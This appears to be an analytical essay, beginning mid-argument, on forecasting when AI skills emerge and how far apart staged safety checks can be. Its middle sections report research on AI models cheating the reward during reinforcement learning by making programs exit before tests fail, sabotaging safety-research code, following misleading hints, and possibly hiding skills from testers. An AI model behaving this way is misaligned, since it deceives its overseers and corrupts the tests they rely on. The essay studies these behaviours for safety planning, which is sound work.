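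The evidence from language models is less direct. In the Pythia models, the loss fell with an exponent α of about 0.083, so the theory predicts that skill frequencies should fall with an exponent of 1.083. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how each would change the network's weights, treated each group as a skill, and measured an exponent of about 1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but is not a strong test of it. The loss on most individual tokens fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such tokens depend on several skills, but concede that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation.

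In the original model, chance does not affect which skills a network learns, because every well-trained network learns them in the same order. Adding chance changes the loss very little. Suppose a network learns the 5,000 most useful skills, has an independent 50 per cent chance of learning each of the next 10,000, and learns none after that. With α at 0.083, the standard deviation of the removable loss across seeds is only about 0.05 per cent.

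Actual runs vary more. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of models with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of about 0.008 between seeds. That would be 0.05 per cent of the removable loss only if the removable loss were about 16, but even guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of just 10.8. These models trained on only 200 million tokens and may have learned far fewer than 10,000 skills, which would make the average vary more between seeds. Their skills may also not have been independent.

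### Whether runs learn skills independently

A small amount of dependence is enough to upset the averaging. If the average correlation between two skills is ρ, the variance of the share learned is

P·(1 − P)·[1/N + ρ·(1 − 1/N)]

where N is now the number of skills. With 10,000 skills, P at 0.5 and ρ at 0.01, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points instead of half a point. This would happen if the skills came in 100 groups of 100 and each run learned either all of a group or none of it.

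The most direct test of whether errors are independent comes from image classifiers. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same network 60,000 times and recorded which of 10,000 test images each run classified correctly. One image was classified correctly in 36.2 per cent of runs and another in 60.7 per cent. If the errors were independent, both would be classified correctly in 21.97 per cent of runs, and they were in 21.83 per cent. Across the whole test set, independent errors would give a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 percentage points, and Jordan measured 0.149.

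That agreement held only for fully trained networks. After a sixteenth of the training, the measured figure was 0.56 points and the prediction was 0.22, which implies an average correlation of about 0.0005 between images. Independence also failed when fine-tuning was unstable and when the test images differed in kind from the training images, such as sketches instead of photographs. This last exception matters because the counting, addition and grammar tests also went beyond the training data. The result also concerns errors on images rather than skills, so it supports the averaging argument only by analogy.

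There are theoretical reasons both for and against expecting a model to learn skills independently. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests that networks learn common skills so much faster than rare ones that the two hardly interfere. But *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) describes skills that a network can learn only after more basic ones. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) models skills as being learned in sequence, like falling dominoes, and reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. If each skill in a chain of ten has a 90 per cent chance of being learned once the previous one has been, the last has a 35 per cent chance overall.

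The two outlier runs in *PolyPythias* got worse on several tests at once, which is also evidence against skills being completely independent. Their loss spiked too, so a developer would have had some warning. Dependence between skills makes the loss harder to predict, and it doesn't make any one skill easier to predict from the recipe.

### Whether larger models escape the coin flip

Frontier models are thousands of times larger than most of the models in these experiments, and several results suggest that they may be large enough for almost every seed to succeed. Every Pythia model of the two largest sizes learned repetition, and the cluster of failures on the counting task disappeared at the largest sizes. Some skills hardly depend on the seed, such as the induction heads that Aoyama and colleagues timed.

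*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of Pythia models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions grew less similar between about steps 256 and 2,000, although their loss kept falling. After that, the larger models' predictions slowly became more similar again, while those of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun.

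This objection is convincing for skills that smaller models already have. It applies less to the newest skills, because models that have only just become large enough to learn a skill are by definition close to the size at which runs begin to succeed. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models with different seeds differed more on rare words at the end of training than at the start, even as they converged on common ones. If dangerous skills draw on rare training material, they may also diverge between seeds, though nobody has tested this.

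The seed matters more at the frontier if P rises slowly with training compute. Suppose P climbs from 10 to 90 per cent while compute triples, and each new generation uses ten times the compute of the last. Then for about 48 per cent of skills, some generation would land in that uncertain range. If P made the same climb while compute grew by only 20 per cent, the figure would be about 8 per cent. Measuring the width of that range for a frontier skill would take many pretraining runs at close to frontier size, which Zhao and colleagues regard as prohibitively expensive.

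## Sudden behaviour changes in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A perfect forecast of pretraining would still leave much of a finished model's behaviour open, because developers go on to fine-tune the model and train it with reinforcement learning. These stages can add a great deal of capability to a model whose pretraining loss is no better than its predecessor's. In December 2026 Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures:

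| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The o3 model scores 22 points above GPT-4o at almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. Three Claude Sonnet models with nearly equal loss scored 130, 133 and 140. The Rupture Brief (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* that each company measures loss on its own private code, so losses can only be compared within a company. Training also doesn't explain the whole OpenAI gap, because o1 and o3 use more computation per answer than GPT-4o does.

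In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast this kind of gain builds up. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index to the base model's perplexity and the finished model's release date. At fixed perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their gain came from something other than lower perplexity. A forecaster who knew the perplexity of next year's model but assumed no further progress in post-training would underestimate its score by about 7 points.

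The release date in this fit stands in for everything except perplexity that improves with time, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Ivanov is also unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models, or would apply if companies agreed to cap perplexity. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* provides suggestive evidence from the wider frontier. The best score on the index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

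More pretraining can even make later fine-tuning less effective. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) studies LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In its experiments, later pretraining checkpoints could be more accurate on the original task but less accurate on the new one after fine-tuning.

### Learning from its own answers

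In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it writes itself instead of the fixed text used in pretraining, so training can directly reward a behaviour only if the model sometimes produces it.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation for how fast a trait spreads through a model's answers. Let p be the share of answers that have the trait. One training update multiplies the probability of answers with the trait by ω1 on average, and the probability of the rest by ω0. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, their equation reduces to

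Δp = p·(1 − p)·(ω1 − ω0)

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits change under natural selection. p grows slowly when it is near 0, because there are hardly any answers to reinforce, and when it is near 1, because hardly any other answers are left to replace.

Now suppose that the trait is a correct answer and that every update multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by the same factor e^g. Starting from a success rate of p0, the rate after t updates is

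p(t) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p0)/p0)·exp(−g·t))

The curve is S-shaped and reaches 50 per cent at

T = (1/g)·ln((1 − p0)/p0) ≈ (1/g)·ln(1/p0)

With g = 0.05 and an initial success rate of one in a million, the onset comes at step 276. At step 138, halfway to the onset, the model still succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. Its success rate later rises from 10 to 90 per cent in 88 steps.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations of the same family for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In these equations, correct methods compete, and a method becomes more common only if its advantage exceeds a threshold that depends partly on the alternatives. A correct but difficult and specialised method can therefore become rarer as an easier one takes over, which a forecast from p0 alone would miss.

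The logarithm in the formula for T also flatters the forecaster, because it assumes that every update finds some successes to reinforce. Soubki and colleagues used 16 questions and 8 answers to each, or 128 answers per update. At that rate, the wait for a first success looks like this:

| Initial success rate | Onset according to the formula, with g = 0.05 | Average number of updates until the first success |
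|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | step 92 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | step 184 | 79 |
| 1 in 1 million | step 276 | 7,800 |
| 1 in 100 million | step 368 | 780,000 |

For rare behaviours, nearly all the wait is for a first success, which happens by chance. Until then there is nothing to reinforce, and p changes only as a side effect of whatever else the model is learning. The length of the wait is very uncertain. If it averages 7,800 updates, it has a 5 per cent chance of ending before update 400 and a 5 per cent chance of lasting beyond update 23,000. A forecaster who knows p0 exactly, but not the random numbers that pick each token, can't narrow that range. In this idealised case the limit is intrinsic for anyone without the random seed, although the developer can shorten the wait by sampling more answers or starting with easier problems.

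Growth after the first success may be slower than the formula implies. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with a single adjustable weight, each update to the weight is proportional to p·(1 − p), so p grows at a rate proportional to p²·(1 − p)². The onset then comes after roughly 1/(g·p0) steps. With p0 at one in a thousand and g still at 0.05, that is about 20,000 steps instead of 138. Common methods rescale the rewards so that rare successes count for more, which should put real runs somewhere between the two. These figures are calculated, and measuring where a large run falls would require tracking p from very small values.

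### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Post-training can also change behaviours that nobody has rewarded or demonstrated. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

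Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the moment when the change happens. They used new training sets, such as bad medical advice, and produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Up to 40 per cent of the answers were misaligned, and 99 per cent were coherent. In one version they trained the smallest possible LoRA adapter, which can push the model's internal state in only one direction. That direction turned sharply during a short stretch of fine-tuning, and the turn corresponded to a sharp change in behaviour.

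*Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) compared the whole range of a model's answers at successive checkpoints. The behaviour changed after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the training loss changes with the weights. The peak might give some warning, but showing that it does would require a test on new runs that counts false alarms, like Howe's test for induction heads.

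Part of the abruptness may come from how answers are scored. Researchers usually ask another language model to rate each answer from 0 to 100. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) follows earlier work in counting an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Suppose the alignment ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and their average falls steadily from 60 to 50, 40 and 30. The share of answers below 30 then rises from 0.1 per cent to 2, 16 and 50 per cent. A cutoff can't explain the sharp turn in the adapter's direction, though, because that measurement doesn't use one.

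Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, find that measured misalignment rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and cutoffs. Across 8 models and 13 training sets, models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that the apparent rapid recovery of misaligned models after a few good examples depended largely on the length of the example answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. They also found only limited evidence for a stable internal signature of the change, so it may be hard to build an alarm that relies on one.

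The effect is reproducible, but when it appears depends on details of the data that a forecaster would probably not think to record.

### When a model learns to cheat

Similarly, in reinforcement learning a model sometimes finds a way to collect the reward without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before the tests can fail. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) examines what else changes when this happens. The researchers first gave a model documents describing such cheats, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew could be cheated.

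Scores on all the measures of misalignment rose when the model learned to cheat, although nothing in the training rewarded deception or sabotage. When asked to work on code for safety research, the finished model tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. The documents presumably raised p0 for cheating and so brought the onset forward. The misalignment also depended on how the cheating was presented. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable cut the later misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated almost all the time. A forecaster could therefore predict exactly when cheating would begin and still be badly wrong about how much misalignment would accompany it.

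Soubki and colleagues studied a milder case and tracked the side effect step by step. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic and added a hint to each question, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, from 10 to 90 per cent, and ran each condition with three seeds for 100 updates. In the final test, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

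Their equation closely tracked this change, but it can't yet forecast changes, because calculating ω for an update requires the model as it stands after that update. In their simplest simulation, where the model chooses from a fixed list of answers, the equation does firmly predict that an output trait can't grow if none of the answers displays it, however strongly that trait would be associated with reward. Language models are more complicated, because rewarding one behaviour changes weights that other behaviours share.

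Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) also aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. If those pressures turn out to be steady over many updates, researchers could extrapolate them to forecast how common the trait will become.

Another approach is to identify in advance which runs are at risk. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, does this for the non-standard language that some models develop in their written reasoning. The drift appeared when reinforcement learning taught a task that the base model could not be made to perform. Koller also proves that supervised fine-tuning does not allow the same unbounded drift. A developer could check before training whether the base model can be made to perform the task, though this wouldn't give the step at which drift begins.

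Results from one company's training may not transfer to another's. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking, in which a model learns to aim for the approval of whatever grades it, and used the test to track a model through reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the test to the public model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not replicate the earlier effect.

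### Smooth curves for average reward

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning is predictable comes from Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They fitted the average reward to

r(C) = r0 + (A − r0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, r0 is the reward at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), and the curve successfully predicted a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Three separate runs of one recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the same shape held when the researchers trained on mathematics and code together, and for a larger model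 that matched a smaller one with a sixth of the compute.

This can be true even if each skill appears abruptly, because the measured reward was an average over 1,000 mathematics problems with 16 answers to each. Suppose the initial success rates range from one in ten to one in a million. With g at 0.05, the formula for T gives onsets from step 44 to step 276, and the average rises gradually throughout. Pretraining loss stays smooth for much the same reason.

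As with the curves that convert loss into accuracy, early data can't determine the ceiling and the midpoint separately. For example, if r0 = 0.3 and B = 1, then after 100 GPU-hours a run with a ceiling of 0.5 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours differs by less than 0.001 from a run with a ceiling of 0.7 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues call fitting all three constants directly "challenging" and instead search over a grid of ceilings and midpoints.

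*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two laws to a 14-billion-parameter model, one S-shaped and one linear in the logarithm of compute. Both described the observed training well, although only the S-shaped law has a ceiling. The paper also fitted both laws to the first 200 steps and extended them to step 350, a shorter lead than a developer planning a much longer run would want.

A curve of average reward doesn't show which problem the model will solve next or how the model earns the reward. If a model learned to cheat partway through training and the grader didn't notice, the reward would go up and the run might look like a success.

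### Behaviours too rare to appear in testing

A developer may test a few thousand requests before release, and users may then send billions. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the test requests to forecast harmful outputs at the larger scale. For each test request, they calculate the probability that the model produces a particular harmful output, even if it never does so in the test. They then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to estimate how high the probability will get among the users' requests.

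The extrapolation uses the score −ln(−ln p), where p is now the probability of the harmful output on one request. Among the highest-scoring requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Suppose one request in 10 has a p of at least 10^(−8) and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^(−4). The exponent here halves when the share becomes 100 times smaller. If the line continues, one request in 100,000 should have a p of at least 1 per cent, and one in 10 million a p of at least 10 per cent. The developer could forecast the 10 per cent figure from a test in which the worst request would produce the output once in 10,000 tries.

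Jones and colleagues made such forecasts across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of requests, and could predict how often high-risk requests would occur when the test set contained none. The forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. A log-normal curve, which falls faster, moderately underestimated the most extreme requests and so severely underestimated how common they were.

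These forecasts apply to a fixed, finished model as the number of requests grows. They don't cover further training, and they need a harmful output specified in advance. But the same probabilities could supply the p0 that the onset formula needs, without waiting for the model to produce the behaviour. Nobody appears to have tried this. Its value would depend on whether the delay before onset is mostly growth or mostly waiting for a first success. With g at 0.05, a tenfold error in p0 shifts the predicted onset by only 46 steps if growth follows the logarithmic formula, but makes the expected wait for a first success ten times too long or too short.

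## What the two kinds of limit mean for staged safety checks

A developer who can't forecast when a dangerous skill will appear can still test for it at set points in training and stop if a test finds it. These staged checks give warning only if they are close enough together, and the spacing needed depends on how quickly the skill grows once a test can detect it. The spacing rule below comes from reasoning, not from an experiment.

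### How far apart the checks can be

Suppose a test can first detect a skill at a certain amount of training compute, and the skill becomes dangerous at w times that amount. The developer runs the test each time compute has grown by a factor of s. After a positive result, compute grows by another factor of r while staff confirm the result and put safeguards in place.

In the worst case, a test takes place just before the skill becomes detectable. The next test comes after compute has grown by a factor of s, and the safeguards are ready after it has grown by s·r. The developer is sure of being in time only if

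s·r ≤ w

With w = 3 and r = 1.2, s can be at most 3/1.2, or 2.5. A developer who tests at every fourfold increase in compute may be too late, because the skill becomes dangerous at 3 times the starting compute, the test detects it at 4 times, and the safeguards are ready at 4.8 times.

Two versions of Anthropic's safety policy suggest that 1.2 is a reasonable value for r. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) aimed for a decision within about a month of the point that triggered full testing. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an illustration in which effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, grows ninefold in a year, or by a factor of 9^(1/12) ≈ 1.2 in a month. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, r would be 1.44, and the widest safe spacing would fall from 2.5 to 2.1.

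A test can also miss a skill the model has. Suppose each test has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. If the errors were independent, two tests within the available window would both miss the skill only 9 per cent of the time, but testers would have to run a check at every 1.6-fold increase. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a tester who prompts the model badly once will probably do so again.

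### When the onset is random

Most skills won't become detectable at the worst possible moment. If the onset is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checks on a logarithmic scale, the chance of being too late is

ln(s·r/w)/ln(s)

whenever s·r is greater than w. The longest exposure is s·r/w, the factor by which compute can grow between the point where the skill becomes dangerous and the point where the safeguards are ready. With w = 3 and r = 1.2 as before:

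| Growth in compute between checks | Chance of being too late | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0% | None |
| 3-fold | 17% | 1.2-fold |
| 4-fold | 34% | 1.6-fold |
| 6-fold | 49% | 2.4-fold |
| 10-fold | 60% | 4-fold |

At ninefold growth a year, a 1.6-fold exposure lasts about two and a half months. A good record is weak evidence that the spacing is safe, because with fourfold spacing a developer would still have a 29 per cent chance of catching three such skills in a row in time.

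Randomness is less of a problem when the developer knows how widely the onset varies. In Howe's thirty small models, the onset ranged from step 5,650 to step 7,400. If such a skill became dangerous at three times its onset, a single check anywhere between steps 7,400 and 14,125 would be in time for all thirty runs. One well-placed check is enough whenever the latest onset divided by the earliest is no more than w/r.

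The hardest case is a skill that goes from undetectable to dangerous almost at once, so w is close to 1. Both s and r are greater than 1, so no spacing can guarantee a warning. The typical exposure is then r·√s, which is 2.4-fold with fourfold spacing and about 1.5-fold with 1.5-fold spacing. Closer checks reduce the exposure but can't remove it, so the developer has to make sure the model can do little harm before the next check.

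### Matching the remedy to the limit

Where the limit is practical, better measurement is the natural remedy, because detecting a skill earlier increases w. For example, fine-tuning let Snell and colleagues forecast an onset from models with 1.9 to 4.3 times less compute, depending on the test. If that lead were the whole of w, and r were 1.2, the widest safe spacing would be between 1.6-fold and 3.6-fold, so checks at every fourfold increase would be slightly too far apart even with their best result.

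An inaccurate forecast can still help a developer schedule safety checks. Suppose the forecast could be wrong by a factor of 2.4 in either direction, like the extrapolation with two combined errors described earlier. The skill could then emerge anywhere within a 5.8-fold range of compute, which three checks spaced 2.5-fold apart would cover. The developer could test for that skill less often outside the range, but skills without a forecast would still need regular checks.

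When an outcome depends on the seed, no forecasting method can determine it from the recipe alone, so the developer has to test the run itself. A developer who retrains a model has to test it again, because a clean result from one run doesn't carry over to another run of the same recipe. On the counting task that Zhao and colleagues studied, some seeds succeeded at sizes where most failed, so a cautious developer would leave a safety margin by starting strict precautions at the smallest size where any run has learned the skill.

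Reversible steps limit the damage from a late warning. A company can release a model to a few users first, keep the previous model ready, and switch back if something goes wrong. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company would replace a model with a weaker one if it could not protect the model adequately, and would delete the weights if the problem was inadequate security. Neither step would recover weights that someone had already stolen, and a company that publishes its weights can't withdraw them.

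Testing also has to come before internal use, because companies may use a model themselves long before they release it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released by early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. A check before release would come too late to prevent harm from such a model inside the company. Even a check before internal use would come too late to prevent harm during reinforcement learning, when a model may already be running code and using tools.

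A developer often won't know which kind of limit applies, so more closely spaced checks are the safer choice, because they help in both cases, while better forecasts help only where the limit is practical. But spacing checks more closely can make each test worse. Anthropic (2026) explains in its published history of the policy that it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six in 2024, partly to avoid rushed testing. At ninefold growth a year, this raises s from 1.7 to 3. To compensate, more careful testing would have to raise w by the same proportion, about 73 per cent.

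### What the companies' rules require

Three leading companies have at some point spaced their checks by effective compute. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, called for evaluations at every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for every sixfold increase. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required full testing once a model's gains on automated tests in risky areas matched what a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring.

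Anthropic also required full testing after six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods, regardless of compute. It based this rule on time because it had no good way to measure the combined effect of these improvements. The rule gave some protection against jumps in capability that come after pretraining.

Version 3.4 has a different schedule. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers from its models as a group, every three to six months. The table gives the smallest w for which each schedule would guarantee a timely warning, with one month to respond:

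| Schedule | Progress of 9-fold a year | Progress of 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2-fold increase (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Every 4-fold increase (Anthropic, version 2.2) | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Every 6-fold increase (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Every 3 months (Anthropic, version 3.4) | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Every 6 months (Anthropic, version 3.4) | 3.6 | 13 |

Faster progress hardly affects schedules based on compute, because the checks come sooner too, but it can quickly make an adequate calendar schedule inadequate. With w at 3 and one month to respond, checks can be five months apart if effective compute grows ninefold a year, but only two months apart if it grows 81-fold.

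There is good evidence of such an acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. If the earlier pace was ninefold a year, the longest safe interval is now between one and three and a half months. Cotra and Denain found an even larger, sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

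Anthropic's policy treats acceleration as a danger in itself. One of its thresholds is met when progress reaches double the earlier rate and AI's contribution to research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic has told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks the company has already crossed it.

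The table is somewhat unfair to version 3.4, because Anthropic can test its models at any time, not only when it publishes a Risk Report. It also publishes a system card with each new model, and an extra analysis when it releases one that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model, the extra analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks, so the deadline doesn't limit how long the skill could go unnoticed before then.

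A schedule based on compute can miss a new dangerous skill. Under version 2.2, a model needed no further testing if it had improved by less than fourfold on the automated tests and had not built up six months of other improvements. Those tests produced a combined score, and a single dangerous skill could appear while that score hardly moved, for the same reason that a skill can appear without any visible change in pretraining loss.

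With fourfold spacing and r at 1.2, Anthropic would need to detect danger at least 4.8-fold in advance. The first version of its policy called for a sixfold buffer, which would have been enough. But Anthropic later admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, and said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Version 2.2 called only for informal forecasts of how test results would change before the next round. It also let the company space checks less than fourfold apart when a model was just below a threshold, as the spacing rule would recommend.

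OpenAI and Google DeepMind also moved away from fixed multiples of compute. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires evaluation of systems that substantially advance the frontier, including important agents that the company uses only internally. It requires safeguards before release for capabilities rated High, and during development for those rated Critical. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 relies on early-warning evaluations, with an alert level set low enough to show that a model might reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. The company can lower the alert level or test more often if progress speeds up. This approach is close to the spacing rule, with the alert level chosen to make w large enough. It works only if the skill shows measurable progress at the alert level.

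Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. They also choose trigger points for lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, based, for example, on time, compute or stage of development. They add a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past.

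The Code thus asks companies to address both kinds of limit, but it doesn't specify how far apart the checks should be or how large the margin should be. A company could technically comply with checks that are too far apart for a skill that improves quickly. The requirement to consider past accuracy is especially useful, because a company that has been surprised before would have to widen its margin.

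### Limits set by perplexity

In the November 2026 essay that contains OpenAI's loss figures, Pachocki proposed using a quantity that developers can forecast well to control progress. As Kaplan describes the plan, companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki judged that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stands.

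overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main levels. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about four and a half months, and to 0.68 in about six. At the pre-2026 rate, it would have taken roughly three years. If a company assessed its models every six months, they could therefore go from the level of the mathematical results to the next expected change in capability between two assessments.

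Loss has several advantages for a staged check. A developer can measure it at every checkpoint for very little money, which brings s close to 1. The scaling law also lets the developer predict before a run starts whether it will cross a limit. A limit on loss would also slow the arrival of skills that nobody has thought to test for, which a test for a specific skill cannot do.

However, nobody knows where to set the loss thresholds. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which levels of loss. The figure of 0.76 was observed after the fact. The range from 0.70 to 0.68 is a forecast, but "further transformative capabilities" is too vague to tell a safety team what to prepare for. The proposal uses loss, which can be predicted with only a small practical limit, to control skills whose limits on prediction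 may be large.

A common limit would also be hard to apply, as Mowshowitz points out, because losses from different companies aren't directly comparable.

Kaplan supports the general idea but objects to relying on loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out three objections. The first is that loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, so a loss-based limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. This objection is the most damaging for forecasting, because a run could stay well below the limit and still produce a dangerous model.

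The second objection is that companies could cheat by adjusting how they train to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to some text that occurs, but it could be as capable as any other model.

Kaplan's third objection is that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica points to a related concern in Kaplan's reply, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. If so, the first model after a limit is lifted might improve by more than usual, which is when widely spaced checks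 work worst.

Ivanov estimates that a cap on perplexity could cut the speed of progress to about half at best (range 35 to 75 per cent), if the results from models with public weights also apply to the leading companies. Halving the speed would turn ninefold annual growth into threefold. With w at 3 and one month to respond, the longest safe interval between checks would then rise from five months to eleven. That would be a considerable benefit, but skills would still emerge under the cap, so companies would still need to test for them.

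Kaplan proposes tracking three measures alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first would close the gap left by reinforcement learning. The second matters for every staged check because w shrinks, possibly to zero, if a model can hide a skill from testers. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

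A company cannot calculate any of these measures from a scaling law before a run begins. It could use a limit on loss to decide whether to start a run, and these measures to decide whether to continue training or begin using the model. One skill can still jump without much change in an overall capability score, so neither approach replaces tests for specific dangers.

### The cyber range that models suddenly solved

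Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network, is a good test of whether partial progress gives warning of an emerging capability. A check that counted only complete break-ins would have shown no skill in GPT-5.6 Sol and fully developed skill in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The underlying change may be less abrupt. A few failed attempts can't rule out a substantial success rate, just as a few failed training runs can't. An attack is also a chain of steps, so a small improvement on each step can greatly raise the chance of completing them all, as with long arithmetic answers.

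The institute had seen gradual progress of this kind on an easier network. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (March 2026) reports how many of 32 steps each model completed with a fixed budget of 10 million tokens. The average rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

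Partial progress gave some warning that models were getting better at long attacks, but extrapolating it would have given a poor estimate of when they would reach 32 steps. The average rose by 8.1 steps in 18 months, and at that rate it would take about another four years to reach 32. The best single attempt was more informative, since it had already completed 22 steps. A developer who wants early warning should watch the best attempts as well as the average, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

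The first success on the easier network came less than eight months before the institute reported the results on the hardest one. If a company had decided in advance to treat that success as a warning, it might have had several months to prepare. But the right warning is easy to pick in hindsight, and OpenAI would have had to treat a result from Anthropic's model as a warning about its own next release.

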